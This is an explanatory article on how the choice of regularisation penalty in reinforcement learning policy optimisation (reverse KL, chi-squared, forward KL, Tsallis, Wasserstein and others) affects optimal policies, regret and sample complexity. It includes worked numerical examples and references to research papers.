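# Regularisation penalties in policy optimisation: how the choice affects regret and robustness

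## What is regularised policy optimisation, and how is its success measured?

Regularised policy optimisation is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The methods train a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, to maximise reward minus a penalty. Usually the penalty grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference policy. Developers of large language models use such a penalty when they fine-tune a model on human preferences or on answers that a program can check, and most use the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Many other penalties exist, and the choice affects how fast a policy improves and how much damage a faulty reward can do.

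### A one-step problem

The simplest setting is the contextual bandit. In each round, a learner observes a situation (the context), picks one action, and sees a noisy reward for that action only. A news site that picks one headline for each visitor faces roughly this problem. *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) sets out the standard form, in which contexts come from a fixed distribution and the learner may revise its policy π between rounds using everything it has observed so far.

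Regularisation adds a second policy to this picture, the reference policy π0, which the learner knows from the start. The penalised objective is

J(π) = (expected reward under π) − (1/η) × D(π, π0)

where D measures the departure from π0 and η is the inverse penalty strength. A small η means a heavy penalty, and an infinite η removes it. Many papers write β for 1/η. Reverse KL takes the probability ratio x = π(a)/π0(a), which records how much more or less likely an action has become, and averages its logarithm over the actions that π takes:

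KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π0(a))

The sum is zero when the two policies agree. It is infinite if π gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under π0, so a policy trained this way can only reweight actions that were already possible under the reference policy.

Suppose, for the rest of this section, that a prompt has two possible answers, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and that the reference policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by e to the power η × reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. It gives B only 23% of the time with η = 1, and 99.96% of the time with η = 10.

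In sequential problems, an action also affects the next situation. Theorists model these problems as Markov decision processes. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) writes their objective as a sum over steps, with a reward and a penalty term at each step. An early departure from the reference can then be worth the penalty because it leads to better situations later.

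A language model fits either description. If the prompt is the context and the whole response is a single action, the problem is a contextual bandit. Alternatively, each token (a word or piece of a word) can be an action, with the prompt and the text so far as the situation. For reverse KL, the two views give the same expected penalty because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The chi-squared divergence, which averages (x − 1)² under the reference, has no such additive rule, so anyone who replaces KL with it has to decide whether to apply the penalty to tokens or to whole responses.

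### Part of the goal, or a way of getting there

People put a penalty into the objective for two quite different reasons, and the formulas look nearly identical.

Sometimes staying close to π0 is part of the goal. Language models often lose some of their earlier abilities during reinforcement learning. Practitioners call this loss the alignment tax, and Zhao and colleagues give it as a main reason for the KL term in fine-tuning. Nayak, Yang and colleagues add in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* that the reference can encode prior knowledge about which actions are good. In this use, π0 stays fixed throughout training, and the target is the policy that maximises J.

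In other cases the goal is plain reward, and the penalty only steadies the route towards it. The learner then measures departure from its own latest policy:

next policy = the π that maximises (expected reward under π) − (1/η) × D(π, current policy)

This scheme is called mirror descent. Because the reference moves with the policy, the penalty limits the size of each step but not how far the policy can move in total. In the two-answer example with η = 1, the first update raises the probability of B from 10% to 23%, the second to 45% and the third to 69%. After ten updates it is 99.96%. With a fixed reference and the same η, it would stay at 23%.

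Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, used this distinction to sort existing algorithms. They showed that trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), a widely used method from 2015, is an approximate form of mirror descent, and that its exact version converges to the policy with the highest plain reward. They also tested algorithms in a small grid world with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, with the largest farthest from the start. Each algorithm ran for 500 iterations of 500 samples, repeated 20 times for each value of η. At moderate η, most of the algorithms occasionally found the path to the largest reward. The one with a fixed η and a fixed uniform reference did not find the optimal policy at any η tested.

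Neu and colleagues concluded that fixing both is a bad choice. That is fair if the goal is reward alone, though one grid world is weak evidence and they caution that the comparison may not hold for other variants. Someone who fine-tunes a language model and wants it to stay near its starting point partly intends it to fall short of the unpenalised optimum.

The distinction also matters when reading theory papers, because an algorithm can use KL even when its goal doesn't include it. In *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* (2026), for example, each policy comes from a KL mirror-descent step, but the measure of success includes only plain loss. Language-model training can combine both uses, with one mechanism that limits each update and a separate KL term that penalises distance from the starting model.

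### Two kinds of regret

Regret is the learner's total shortfall over T rounds compared with the best policy it could have used from the start. A penalised objective makes "best" ambiguous, so regret has two versions.

- **True-reward regret** adds up (highest achievable expected reward) − (expected reward of the policy in use), with no penalty counted.
- **Regularised regret** adds up J(π*) − J(π), where π is the policy in use and π* is the policy that maximises J.

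Here is how three policies fare, per round, in the two-answer example with η = 1.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference | Penalised value J | Regularised shortfall | True-reward shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (B 10%) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Maximiser of J (B 23%) | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Always B | 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.30 | 1.46 | 0 |

Over a thousand rounds, the policy that maximises J has zero regularised regret but a true-reward regret of about 768. Always answering B brings the true-reward regret to zero, with a regularised regret of about 1,461. Even the untrained reference, which receives a tenth of the available reward, scores higher on the penalised objective than always answering B, which receives all of it.

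The gap shrinks as the penalty weakens. At η = 10, the maximiser of J loses only 0.0004 of true reward per round. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that, in general, the two regrets are nearly equal when η is large but can differ so much when η is small that an algorithm with very low regularised regret may have ordinary regret far above the best possible.

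A short calculation gives the size of the possible discrepancy under KL. Let a* be the action with the highest reward. A policy that always takes a* pays a penalty of (1/η) log(1/π0(a*)), and its penalised value cannot exceed J(π*). Meanwhile the expected reward of any policy π is at least J(π), because the penalty is never negative. Putting the two together,

true-reward shortfall ≤ regularised shortfall + (1/η) log(1/π0(a*))

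The last term in the example is 0.23 at η = 10, which gives an informative bound, but 2.3 at η = 1, which makes the bound useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The term can be larger for language models, where the best response may be very unlikely under the reference. If its probability were 10⁻²⁰, the logarithm would be about 46, and η would have to exceed 460 to bring the term below 0.1. The term also recurs in every round, so for a fixed η this inequality allows true-reward regret to grow in proportion to T even when regularised regret barely grows. To keep the sum of these terms at the order of √T, the usual growth of regret in unpenalised bandits, η has to grow like √T.

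When the learner works from a fixed dataset, or when only the final policy matters, theorists measure sample complexity instead of regret. This is the number of observations needed to find an ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose shortfall is at most ε. The shortfall can again be measured on either the regularised objective J or plain reward. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, use J and stress that the shortfall therefore depends on η. On that measure the number of samples can grow like 1/ε, whereas on plain reward it grows at least like 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is the difference between a hundred and ten thousand samples, ignoring constants. This saving applies only to the penalised problem, so a claim that KL makes learning faster is hard to interpret without knowing which shortfall it refers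 to.

### Convexity, strong convexity and the conjugate

The faster rates come from the curvature of the penalty, and three definitions are enough to follow the argument.

A function is **convex** if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two points on it. For example, f(x) = (x − 1)²/2 equals 0.5 at both x = 0 and x = 2, so the line between those points is at 0.5 throughout, while the function drops to 0 at the midpoint, x = 1.

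A function F is **μ-strongly convex** in a norm (a way of measuring distance) if, halfway between any two points p and q, its value is below the average of F(p) and F(q) by at least μ/8 times the squared distance between them. For example, the negative entropy Σ p log p is 0 at the policies (1, 0) and (0, 1) and −0.69 halfway between them. The ℓ1 distance between these policies, which is the sum of the absolute differences, is 2, so μ = 1 requires a gap of at least 0.5, and the actual gap is 0.69.

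How strongly convex a regulariser is depends on the norm used to measure it. *Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global costs* (2020) proves that negative entropy is 1-strongly convex in the ℓ1 norm, whatever the number of actions, and that half the squared Euclidean length is 1-strongly convex in the Euclidean norm. In the ℓ1 norm, the paper gives half the squared length a constant of only 1/d, where d is the number of actions.

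Papers can correctly describe KL as strongly convex or as not strongly convex, depending on whether they mean the penalty as a function of the policy or the function f that defines it. As a function of the whole policy, KL(π‖π0) differs from negative entropy only by a linear term, so it is strongly convex in the ℓ1 norm. Like many penalties, KL is also an f-divergence, which means it averages a convex function f of the probability ratio x under the reference policy. For KL, f(x) = x log x, which Zhao and colleagues, in their offline analysis, class as convex but not strongly convex. Its second derivative is 1/x, which falls to 0.01 at x = 100, whereas the second derivative of (x − 1)²/2 is 1 everywhere.

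The **convex conjugate** of a penalty is the highest penalised value that any policy can reach, as a function of the rewards. For KL it is (1/η) log(average under π0 of e^(η × reward)). In the two-answer example this is 0.16 at η = 1 and 0.77 at η = 10, and it approaches the maximum reward, 1, as the penalty vanishes. This is why it is also called the smoothed max operator, as in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

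The slope of the conjugate equals the optimal policy. For example, raising the reward of B from 1 to 1.1 at η = 1 increases the conjugate by about 0.024, which is close to 0.1 times the 23% probability of B. If the penalty is strongly convex, this slope cannot change abruptly, so a small error in the estimated rewards changes the policy only a little. Without a penalty, a tiny error can switch the policy entirely from one answer to another when their rewards are nearly equal.

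### How reverse KL became the default

Several lines of work arrived at KL separately. Maximum-entropy methods reward a policy for keeping its actions varied, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. In robotics and control, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, kept expected return as the goal but put a KL limit on each update. They worried that a policy chosen only for its observed return would abandon states where the learner had tried only bad actions. The limit led to the exponential reweighting of the old policy used in the two-answer example, and TRPO later built on a similar idea. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, used the conjugate to treat a much larger class of penalties in one framework, but practitioners continued to favour KL. Reinforcement learning from human feedback,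 in which a model learns from people's comparisons of its answers, tied the KL term to a fixed reference model and made it part of the goal, rather than just a way to steady updates. Zhao and colleagues, in their work on online learning, report that nearly all such training of language models uses this form, and direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, also starts from it. KL probably spread partly because it is convenient. It is the only divergence that is both an f-divergence, which makes it easy to estimate by averaging over samples, and a Bregman divergence, the kind of distance that mirror descent uses.

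## Which penalties are used, and what policy does each produce?

KL is one of many f-divergences. Replacing its x log x with another convex function f of the probability ratio x gives the forward KL, chi-squared (χ²) and Jensen–Shannon divergences, among others. The same calculation gives the best policy for nearly all of them, and that policy depends on the slope of f.

### The optimal policy for any f-divergence

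In a single situation, the problem is to choose non-negative probabilities π(a) that sum to one and maximise

Σ π(a) r(a) − (1/η) Σ π0(a) f(π(a)/π0(a))

Suppose the learner adds a little probability to action a. Expected reward rises at the rate r(a). The penalty term changes at the rate (1/η) f′(x), because the π0(a) in front of f cancels the one inside it. At the best policy, no transfer of probability from one action to another can help, so r(a) − (1/η) f′(x) must equal the same number λ for every action that keeps some probability. Rearranging gives f′(x) = η(r(a) − λ), and therefore

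π(a) = π0(a) × (f′)⁻¹(η(r(a) − λ))

Here (f′)⁻¹ takes a slope and returns the ratio x at which f has that slope, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states this formula for functions whose slope has no finite value at x = 0, such as KL, whose slope falls to minus infinity there. The χ² penalty has a slope of −1 at zero, so the formula can return a negative probability for an action with a very low reward, when the correct probability is zero. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives the version that sets these negative probabilities to zero. Its solution is unique if f is strictly convex and the reference policy gives every action a positive probability.

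Adding the same constant to every reward raises λ by that constant and leaves the policy unchanged. This is convenient for training on human preferences, because comparisons between two answers reveal only differences in reward.

λ usually has to be found numerically. Belousov and Peters (2018), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, obtained explicit formulas only for KL and χ². *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) expands a smooth f-divergence as a series in powers of (x − 1), and shows that the policy has no analytic expression once the series runs past the fifth power. With few actions, λ is still easy to find numerically, because every probability falls or stays at zero as λ rises. A program can try a value, check whether the probabilities sum to more or less than one, and adjust. A language model has far too many possible responses to compute that sum,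 so training has to approximate the optimal policy.

### The common f-divergences

In this table, s stands for η(r(a) − λ).

| Penalty | f(x) | f′(x) | f″(x) | Optimal ratio x | Exact zeros? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | x log x | log x + 1 | 1/x | e^(s − 1) | No |
| Forward KL | −log x | −1/x | 1/x² | −1/s, with s < 0 | No |
| Jensen–Shannon | x log x − (x + 1) log((x + 1)/2) | log(2x/(1 + x)) | 1/(x(1 + x)) | e^s/(2 − e^s), with s < log 2 | No |
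| χ² | (x − 1)²/2 | x − 1 | 1 | max(0, 1 + s) | Yes |
| Mixed χ² | x log x + (x − 1)²/2 | log x + x | 1 + 1/x | W(e^s) | No |
| Total variation | abs(x − 1)/2 | −½ below 1, ½ above 1 | 0 except at 1 | No single formula | Yes |
| α-divergence | (x^α − αx + α − 1)/(α(α − 1)) | (x^(α − 1) − 1)/(α − 1) | x^(α − 2) | (1 + (α − 1)s)^(1/(α − 1)), with negative bases set to 0 if α > 1 | Only if α > 1 |

W is the Lambert function, which solves W e^W = z for a given z. The Jensen–Shannon row uses Wu and colleagues' definition, which is twice the usual one.

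Whether an action's probability can fall to zero depends on f′ near x = 0. Under KL, the penalty grows at an unbounded rate as the probability approaches zero, so every action that was possible under the reference stays possible. Under χ², that rate stays finite, so a low enough reward drives the action's probability to zero.

The growth of f′ for large x determines how far the probability of a rare action can rise. Between x = 1 and x = 10, f′ rises by 9 under χ², by 2.3 under KL and by 0.9 under forward KL. For all x, f′ stays below zero under forward KL and below log 2 (about 0.69) under Jensen–Shannon.

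*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) introduced the mixed χ² penalty, which combines the steep slope of KL near zero with the steady growth of χ² at large ratios. The penalty therefore limits the probability of rare actions without reducing any action's probability to zero.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies. It works differently because its slope has only two values. Moving a given amount of probability from one action to another adds the same penalty however much has already moved. The best policy therefore takes all the probability from each action whose reward is more than 1/η below the maximum, moves it to the best action, and leaves the other actions' probabilities unchanged.

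### A worked example

In this example, π0 gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and η = 2. The best action is also the least likely under π0, which is the case where the penalties differ most.

- **KL** multiplies the reference probabilities by e⁰, e¹ and e², which gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739. Dividing by their sum, 2.154, gives (0.28, 0.38, 0.34).
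- **χ²** has λ equal to the average reward under π0, which is 0.25, as long as nothing needs clipping. The ratios 1 + 2(r − 0.25) are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so the policy is (0.30, 0.45, 0.25).
- **Forward KL** needs a numerical search, which gives λ ≈ 1.104. The ratios 1/(2(λ − r)) lead to (0.27, 0.25, 0.48).

At η = 8, the χ² formula with λ = 0.25 would give A a ratio of −1. With A removed, the other two probabilities sum to one when λ = 0.4375, which gives B a ratio of 1.5 and C a ratio of 5.5. This table gives the probabilities of A, B and C for the smooth penalties.

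| Penalty | η = 2 | η = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.002, 0.052, 0.946 |
| Forward KL | 0.27, 0.25, 0.48 | 0.07, 0.07, 0.85 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.08, 0.14, 0.77 | 0.0002, 0.005, 0.995 |
| χ² | 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 | 0, 0.45, 0.55 |
| Mixed χ² | 0.45, 0.37, 0.18 | 0.07, 0.47, 0.45 |

Under a total variation penalty, the policy changes in jumps as η increases. It stays at π0 while η is below 1, is (0, 0.3, 0.7) when η is between 1 and 2, and always takes C when η is above 2.

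C rises less under χ² than under either form of KL because of how the slope f′ changes with the ratio. For any two actions that keep some probability, the optimality condition sets the difference between their slopes to η times the difference between their rewards. For A and C at η = 2, this difference is 2. Under χ² the slope is x − 1, so the ratios also differ by only 2 (2.5 for C and 0.5 for A). Under KL the slope is logarithmic, so the ratio for C is e², or about 7.4, times the ratio for A. Under forward KL, the reciprocals of the ratios differ by about 2 (1/0.45 for A and 1/4.8 for C). A rare action needs a large ratio to gain much probability, and the χ² slope is steepest at large ratios. The mixed penalty limits C further because it adds a KL term to the χ² term.

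The ranking can change with η, as forward KL gives C more probability than KL does at η = 2 but less at η = 8. The slope of forward KL falls very steeply as x approaches zero, so A and B each keep about 7% even when the penalty is weak.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) compares how far χ² and KL let a policy raise the probability of a very rare action. It caps the divergence at a fixed value instead of subtracting a penalty. If the reference policy gives an action probability δ, the new policy can raise it to order √δ under χ² and order 1/log(1/δ) under KL. For a one-in-a-million action and a cap of 1, the maximum is about 0.1% under χ² and 9.5% under KL. The χ² cap therefore leaves much less room to exploit an error in the reward for such an action, but it also limits how much the policy can favour a rare answer that is excellent and correctly rewarded.

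### A χ² policy without an explicit penalty

Developers of language models often sample answers, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Russo proves that the exact version of this procedure solves a policy improvement problem with a χ² limit, even though the procedure has no explicit penalty.

The one-step case follows from Bayes' rule. Let r(a) be the probability that action a succeeds and r̄ the average success rate under π0. A successful sample contains action a with probability π0(a) r(a)/r̄. The χ² formula gives the same policy when η = 1/r̄. If the rewards in the three-action example are success probabilities, then r̄ = 0.25, η = 4 and the policy is (0, 0.6, 0.4).

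Russo also shows that the relative improvement equals the χ² divergence from the reference at every state. In the example, the success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.70, a relative gain of 1.8, and the divergence is also 1.8. So the procedure changes the policy only as much as it improves it, which can be very little. In Russo's own example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the reference picks each with equal probability. Imitating the successes raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the available gain.

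### The α-divergence family

The α-divergences connect several of these penalties through one parameter. Setting α = 2 gives χ², while the limit is reverse KL as α approaches 1 and forward KL as α approaches 0. The curvature is x^(α − 2), so a higher α penalises large ratios more and small ratios less. Belousov and Peters use "reverse KL" for the divergence called forward KL above, and Russo also swaps the two labels.

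Belousov and Peters describe how the policy changes with α when the reference is uniform over actions. When α is very negative, the policy gives almost all the probability to the best action and spreads the remainder evenly over the others, a rule known in reinforcement learning as ε-greedy. At α = 1 it is the softmax policy, in which probabilities are proportional to e^(η × reward). When α is large and positive, the policy removes a few of the worst actions and gives the rest almost equal probability, a rule that Belousov and Peters named ε-elimination.

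Some of these policies also appear in algorithms that were not derived from a penalty. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, chooses moves by simulating many continuations, using a hand-designed rule to allocate the simulations. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the share of simulations each move receives approximates the forward KL policy, with a neural network's initial move probabilities as the reference. The effective penalty weakens roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. Their variant, which uses the exact forward KL policy instead, outperformed the original on Atari games and continuous control tasks, and they argue that it helps most when simulations are few. An older search rule, UCT, corresponds to a divergence based on square roots of probabilities, which is α = ½ up to a constant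 factor.

The choice of α has little effect when the penalty is heavy. *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes* (Belousov and Peters, 2019) shows that every smooth f-divergence behaves like χ² in this limit. All the ratios stay near 1, where any smooth f is approximately a multiple of (x − 1)². At η = 0.1, the KL, forward KL and χ² policies in the three-action example agree to within 0.001 for every action. So if an algorithm takes very small steps, changing the divergence improves any one step very little.

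### Entropies and the log-barrier

Some regularisers have no reference policy. They reward a policy for spreading its probability across actions, which usually amounts to penalising it for moving away from the uniform policy.

**Shannon entropy**, −Σ π(a) log π(a), corresponds to KL, so its optimal policy is the softmax.

**Tsallis entropy**, (1 − Σ π(a)^q)/(q − 1), becomes Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. The policy can give some actions zero probability when q is greater than 1, but every action keeps some probability when q is between 0 and 1. At q = ½, each probability is proportional to 1/(λ − r(a))².

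Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, studied half the Tsallis entropy with q = 2. The optimal policy for one step is

π(a) = max(0, η r(a) − τ)

where the threshold τ makes the probabilities sum to one. With rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and η = 1, it gives (0, 0.25, 0.75), whereas the softmax gives (0.19, 0.31, 0.51). This is the χ² policy with a uniform reference and an η multiplied by the number of actions, which explains why both penalties produce zeros.

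The softmax can put a lot of probability on poor actions when there are many of them, and Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid this. Suppose one action has a reward of 1, another 999 have a reward of 0, and η = 5. The softmax picks the good action only 13% of the time, while the sparse policy always picks it. More generally, with d actions, the loss of reward in one step is at most (log d)/η for the softmax and at most 1/(2η) for the sparse policy, whatever the value of d. A weaker penalty would also help the softmax pick the good action, but η would have to grow with log d.

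The **log-barrier** penalty is −Σ log π(a). Its optimal policy, π(a) = 1/(η(λ − r(a))), has the same form as the forward KL policy with a uniform reference. The penalty becomes infinite if any probability reaches zero, so every action keeps a positive probability, which is useful when a bad action might later become good.

### Bregman divergences, and why KL is in both families

A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function φ of the whole policy. Draw the tangent to φ at π0 and measure how far φ lies above it at π:

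D(π, π0) = φ(π) − φ(π0) − ∇φ(π0)·(π − π0)

If φ is a sum of separate terms for each action, then at the optimum the slope of φ at π(a) equals its slope at π0(a) plus η(r(a) − λ), unless the probability reaches zero. Choosing negative entropy as φ generates KL, as *Convergence of Score-Based Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) notes. Choosing the log-barrier generates the Itakura–Saito divergence, which *Topological Data Analysis with Bregman Divergences* (2016) writes as the sum of x − log x − 1 over the actions.

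Half the squared Euclidean length generates half the squared distance, Σ (π(a) − π0(a))²/2, and the optimal policy is max(0, π0(a) + η(r(a) − λ)). In the three-action example with η = 2, this policy is (0, 0.1, 0.9). The χ² penalty also uses squared differences, but it gave C only 0.25 because it divides each one by π0(a), which makes the penalty for the same change in probability six times as large for C as for A.

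KL is both an f-divergence and a Bregman divergence, and the second derivatives show why this is unusual. For an f-divergence, the curvature along one action is f″(x)/π0(a), where x = π(a)/π0(a). For a Bregman divergence, the curvature depends on π alone, because the reference enters only through the tangent, which has no curvature. An f-divergence can meet this condition if f″(x) = c/x for some constant c, since its curvature is then c/π(a), the same as KL's. This is only a sketch, but *Information Measures* (2014) proves that, for two or more actions, KL is the only divergence in both families, up to a constant factor. *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (2026) notes that the α-divergences also belong to both families for positive measures, whose totals need not equal one. This exception does not apply to policies, which always sum to one.

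KL updates add up, so two updates with η = 2, each measured from the latest policy, give exactly the same result as one update with η = 4 from the original reference. With χ², one update with η = 4 gives (0, 0.6, 0.4) in the three-action example, while two updates with η = 2 give (0.015, 0.47, 0.51). The first update makes C less rare, so the second incurs a smaller penalty for raising it further. Much of the protection χ² gives against rare actions therefore depends on keeping the reference fixed.

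### Rényi and Wasserstein penalties

The **Rényi divergence** of order α is log(Σ π0(a) x^α)/(α − 1). It is an increasing function of the α-divergence with the same α, so a limit on one produces the same policy as the corresponding limit on the other. It behaves differently as a penalty, because the logarithm makes the penalty for large departures relatively small. For α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), which can stop being convex when the policy concentrates on a rare action. A learner may then settle on a policy that is only locally best.

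The **Wasserstein distance** needs one extra input, a distance between every pair of actions. It is the smallest possible total, over all ways of moving probability to turn π0 into π, of the amount moved times the distance it moves. The optimal policy moves the probability π0 gives each action a to the action b with the highest r(b) − distance(a, b)/η. If every pair of different actions is one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance reduces to total variation.

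Suppose instead that A is 1 unit from B and 6 from C, and that B is 5 from C. At η = 4, all of A's probability moves to B, while C is too far away for any probability to move there. The policy is (0, 0.9, 0.1). No other penalty described here produces that pattern, because the others ignore distances between actions. This penalty also doesn't depend on how rare the destination is, so probability can move to an action that never occurs under π0, which KL and χ² rule out. For a language model, the distance might reflect meaning, so that switching to a paraphrase would incur only a small penalty.

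### Which penalties are strongly convex?

Strong convexity of f requires f″(x) to stay above some positive constant at every ratio x. The χ² and mixed χ² penalties meet this condition with a constant of 1. Reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon fail because their curvature falls towards zero at large ratios. Within the α-family, only α = 2 meets the condition, because curvature falls towards zero at large ratios for lower values of α and at ratios near zero for higher values. Total variation also fails because it has no curvature except at its kink.

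The failures are not absolute, because a probability cannot exceed one, so x cannot exceed 1/π0(a), and Latham and Moharrami require curvature only over that range. For KL, the curvature there is at least π0(a). This bound is 0.1 for C in the example, which is usable, but it is practically zero for a response with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰.

As a function of the whole policy, the χ² penalty is 1-strongly convex in the ℓ1 norm, as is KL. The sparse Tsallis and log-barrier regularisers are strongly convex in the Euclidean norm. Total variation and the Wasserstein distance above are not strongly convex in any norm, which is why their policies change discontinuously.

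### The same η is not the same distance

When penalties are compared by changing f at a fixed η, part of the difference between the resulting policies comes from the penalties' scale. In the three-action example at η = 2, 15% of the probability moves to different actions under the mixed χ² penalty, 30% under χ², 32% under KL, 38% under forward KL and 67% under Jensen–Shannon. The curvature of f at x = 1 is ½ for Jensen–Shannon, 1 for KL and χ², and 2 for the mixed penalty.

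Papers also define the same penalty differently. Wu and colleagues and Latham and Moharrami write χ² as (x − 1)², without the factor of ½, which is equivalent to halving η. With η set to 2, A would then keep 0.45 of the probability instead of 0.30. Latham and Moharrami also use η for the multiplier of the penalty, so a larger η means a heavier penalty in their paper. Reward scale also matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as doubling η. Belousov and Peters suggest limiting the divergence and letting the algorithm find η, which removes the dependence on reward scale, although a limit of 0.5 still constrains the policy differently under KL and χ².

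Comparing the penalties is fairer when η is tuned separately for each, so that the policies match on a relevant measure such as expected reward. Here are three penalties from the example, each tuned to an expected reward of 0.53.

| Penalty | η | Probabilities of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.59 | 0.32, 0.29, 0.39 |
| Reverse KL | 2.00 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 |
| χ² | 2.51 | 0.22, 0.49, 0.29 |

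The remaining differences come from the shape of f, not the strength of the penalty. The χ² policy reaches the same reward mostly by moving probability from A to B, which was already fairly common, while the forward KL policy keeps more probability on A and relies more on the rare action C. An experiment that tries only one value of η per penalty cannot separate this effect from a difference in strength.

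## Why does a curved penalty make estimation errors cost less?

In the examples so far, the learner knew the rewards. In practice it estimates them from noisy observations or human comparisons, then computes the best policy for those estimates. That policy falls a little short of the optimum on the true penalised objective J. If the penalty is strongly convex, the shortfall is roughly proportional to the square of the estimation error, so estimates that are ten times as accurate reduce it about a hundredfold. Without a penalty, the same gain in accuracy can reduce the shortfall by only tenfold.

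### The loss as the height of a curve above its tangent

Let r be the true rewards, r̂ the estimates and π̂ the best policy for the estimates. Write H(π) for the whole penalty term, (1/η) D(π, π0), and H* for its convex conjugate, which is the highest penalised value any policy can reach with given rewards. The true penalised value of π̂ and its value under the estimated rewards are

J(π̂) = Σ π̂(a) r(a) − H(π̂)

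H*(r̂) = Σ π̂(a) r̂(a) − H(π̂)

The penalty is the same in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

J(π̂) = H*(r̂) + Σ π̂(a) (r(a) − r̂(a))

The slope of the conjugate at r̂ is π̂, so the right-hand side is the tangent to H* at r̂, extended as far as r. The best achievable value, J(π*), is H*(r) itself. The loss is therefore the gap between the curve and the tangent:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = H*(r) − H*(r̂) − Σ π̂(a) (r(a) − r̂(a))

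This is a Bregman divergence generated by the conjugate. The identity doesn't require an explicit formula for the optimal policy. Zhao and colleagues use it to analyse offline data. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by taking small steps along the gradient of the objective.

With a KL penalty, the loss also equals (1/η) KL(π̂‖π*). Labbi and colleagues point out that an earlier proof relied on this identity, which fails for a general f-divergence. They also point out that a Taylor expansion of the conjugate can replace it.

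The square comes from the second-order term of the expansion. A smooth curve and its tangent have the same height and slope at the point of contact, so the gap between them starts with that term. Near that point, doubling the distance from it roughly quadruples the gap. The gap is larger when H* curves more sharply, and strong convexity of the penalty limits how sharply H* can curve.

With no penalty, H*(r) is the largest reward. Its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and if you extend a tangent past a kink, the gap between it and the graph grows linearly. Suppose action A has a true reward of 0.50 and action B has 0.69, but the learner estimates 0.60 and 0.59. It picks A and loses 0.19, nearly twice the error in each estimate. If the errors are only 0.05, the learner can still make the same mistake when the true rewards differ by 0.09, and it then loses 0.09, so halving the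 errors roughly halves the worst loss.

These are worst cases. In the three-action example from the previous section, where the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 0.5 and 1, an unpenalised learner that misjudges one reward by 0.1 loses nothing, because C still looks best. Unpenalised learning is slow when the gaps between the actions' rewards are about as small as the estimation errors, and a guarantee for every problem has to cover those cases.

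### From squared error to a 1/n rate

The average of n independent observations has a typical error proportional to 1/√n. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a hundred observations of an action give an error of about 0.1, and four hundred give about 0.05. A loss proportional to the error falls as 1/√n, while a loss proportional to its square falls as 1/n. Reducing the loss to ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² samples in the first case and 1/ε in the second, which are the rates given in the opening section.

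Zhao and colleagues checked the rate by simulation. They used two-armed bandits from their proofs, chosen because they are especially hard to learn, and averaged 100 trials for each sample size n. If the loss falls as 1/n, plotting it against n on logarithmic axes should give a line with slope −1. The fitted slopes were consistent with this for both KL and χ².

The squared error gives a better bound only when the error is small enough. Let s be the spread of the errors, meaning the largest minus the smallest. The loss is at most s under any penalty, because π̂ is at least as good as π* on the estimated objective. Under KL or χ², strong convexity in the ℓ1 norm also bounds the loss by ηs²/8, which is smaller than s when s is below 8/η. At η = 2 that is always true for rewards and estimates between 0 and 1, but at η = 1,000 the errors must be within about 0.008 of one another. A weaker penalty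 (larger η) therefore requires a smaller spread before the squared bound helps, and the advantage disappears as η grows without limit. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern in their lower bound for KL, where the required number of samples grows like the smaller of η/ε and 1/ε², apart from factors for the data and the class of rewards.

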